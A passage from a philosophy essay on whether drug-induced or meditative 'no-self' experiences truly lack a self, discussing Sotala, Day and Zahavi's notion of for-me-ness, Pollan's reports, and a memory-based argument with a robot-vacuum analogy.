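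Not everyone who talks about no-self means that the sense of self disappears. In *A non-mystical explanation of "no-self"*, Kaj Sotala (2020) compares the sense of looking out from behind one's eyes to a location tag. One part of the mind marks where "I" am, and other parts treat that mark as the current position on a map. He suggests an exercise of looking at an object and then noticing what it feels like to be someone looking at it. He says most approaches aim to see the sense of self for what it is, since a person who got rid of it entirely would be unable to function. He also says that none of this implies there is no external world.

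### Whether every experience is given to someone

Dan Zahavi thinks that even the most extreme reports describe a kind of self. When someone smells coffee, the smell is present to them in a way it isn't to anyone watching. Day and Zahavi call this for-me-ness and regard it as a minimal self. It isn't an extra sensation alongside the smell, and it doesn't require a thought about oneself or awareness of owning the experience. On their interpretation, people in the most extreme states lose their name, body, place and past but keep for-me-ness, so they are aware of existing without any idea of who they are. Day and Zahavi compare this to waking up with complete amnesia in a dark room, unable to move.

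Day and Zahavi point to Pollan's terror, which he says outlasted his "I", and argue that such terror is hard to understand unless the experience mattered to someone. But that only shows that someone was terrified, not that the terror included any awareness of who was having it. They themselves distinguish an experience having an owner from the owner appearing in it.

Their argument about Pollan's choice of words is better. Elsewhere in his book, he describes the ego as an inner neurotic that insists on running the mental show. When he says his ego vanished, he may mean only that this neurotic was gone. He also warns that words fail him, but Letheby and Millière both leave out this warning when they quote him.

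Some of the disagreement is about terminology. Millière now accepts that every conscious state has for-me-ness but doesn't think it should be called self-consciousness. Letheby disagrees more deeply, because he thinks some drug-induced states lack for-me-ness altogether. The reports probably can't settle this. Day and Zahavi say that if Zahavi's view is correct, it applies to every conscious state a priori, meaning independently of any particular evidence. In that case, the 411 accounts can illustrate the view but can't test it.

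If only for-me-ness remains, the person no longer has a conscious self-model in the sense that matters for the separation claim. For-me-ness doesn't track the person's position, body or history, so it can't be wrong about them.

### Remembering an experience with no self in it

Anyone who reports a selfless experience has to remember it as their own, which seems to require that they were aware of themselves at the time. The argument runs as follows:

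1. People can remember an experience as their own only if they experienced it as their own when it happened.
2. The people who report selfless experiences remember them as their own.
3. So those experiences were not selfless.

The opening premise looks doubtful. A robot vacuum cleaner could store unlabelled pictures from its camera and later label them all as its own, just as JP-B4 could do with its joint readings without checking whose they were. Likewise, someone might remember a burst of bliss and conclude "that happened to me", because people normally remember only their own experiences in this way. Recalling the experience would then involve the self, even if the experience itself did not.

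But memory can also leave out a sense of self that was part of the experience. A person may recall the terror or the bliss and forget a faint sense of having been there. Many of the accounts that Day and Zahavi studied say that the experience was too strange to describe, understand or even remember properly. One writer remembers ego loss only as "a pale fact, not a reality".

Metzinger doubts that it would help to ask people during the experience instead. He compares this to opening a refrigerator to check whether the light is off when the door is closed. Opening the door turns the light on, just as turning one's attention inwards creates the sense of someone paying attention. He thinks science may eventually establish from outside whether a minimal sense of self is present, although the person could never confirm it. Researchers would first have to learn which brain activity accompanies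 a sense of self, and they would probably have to start from people's own reports.
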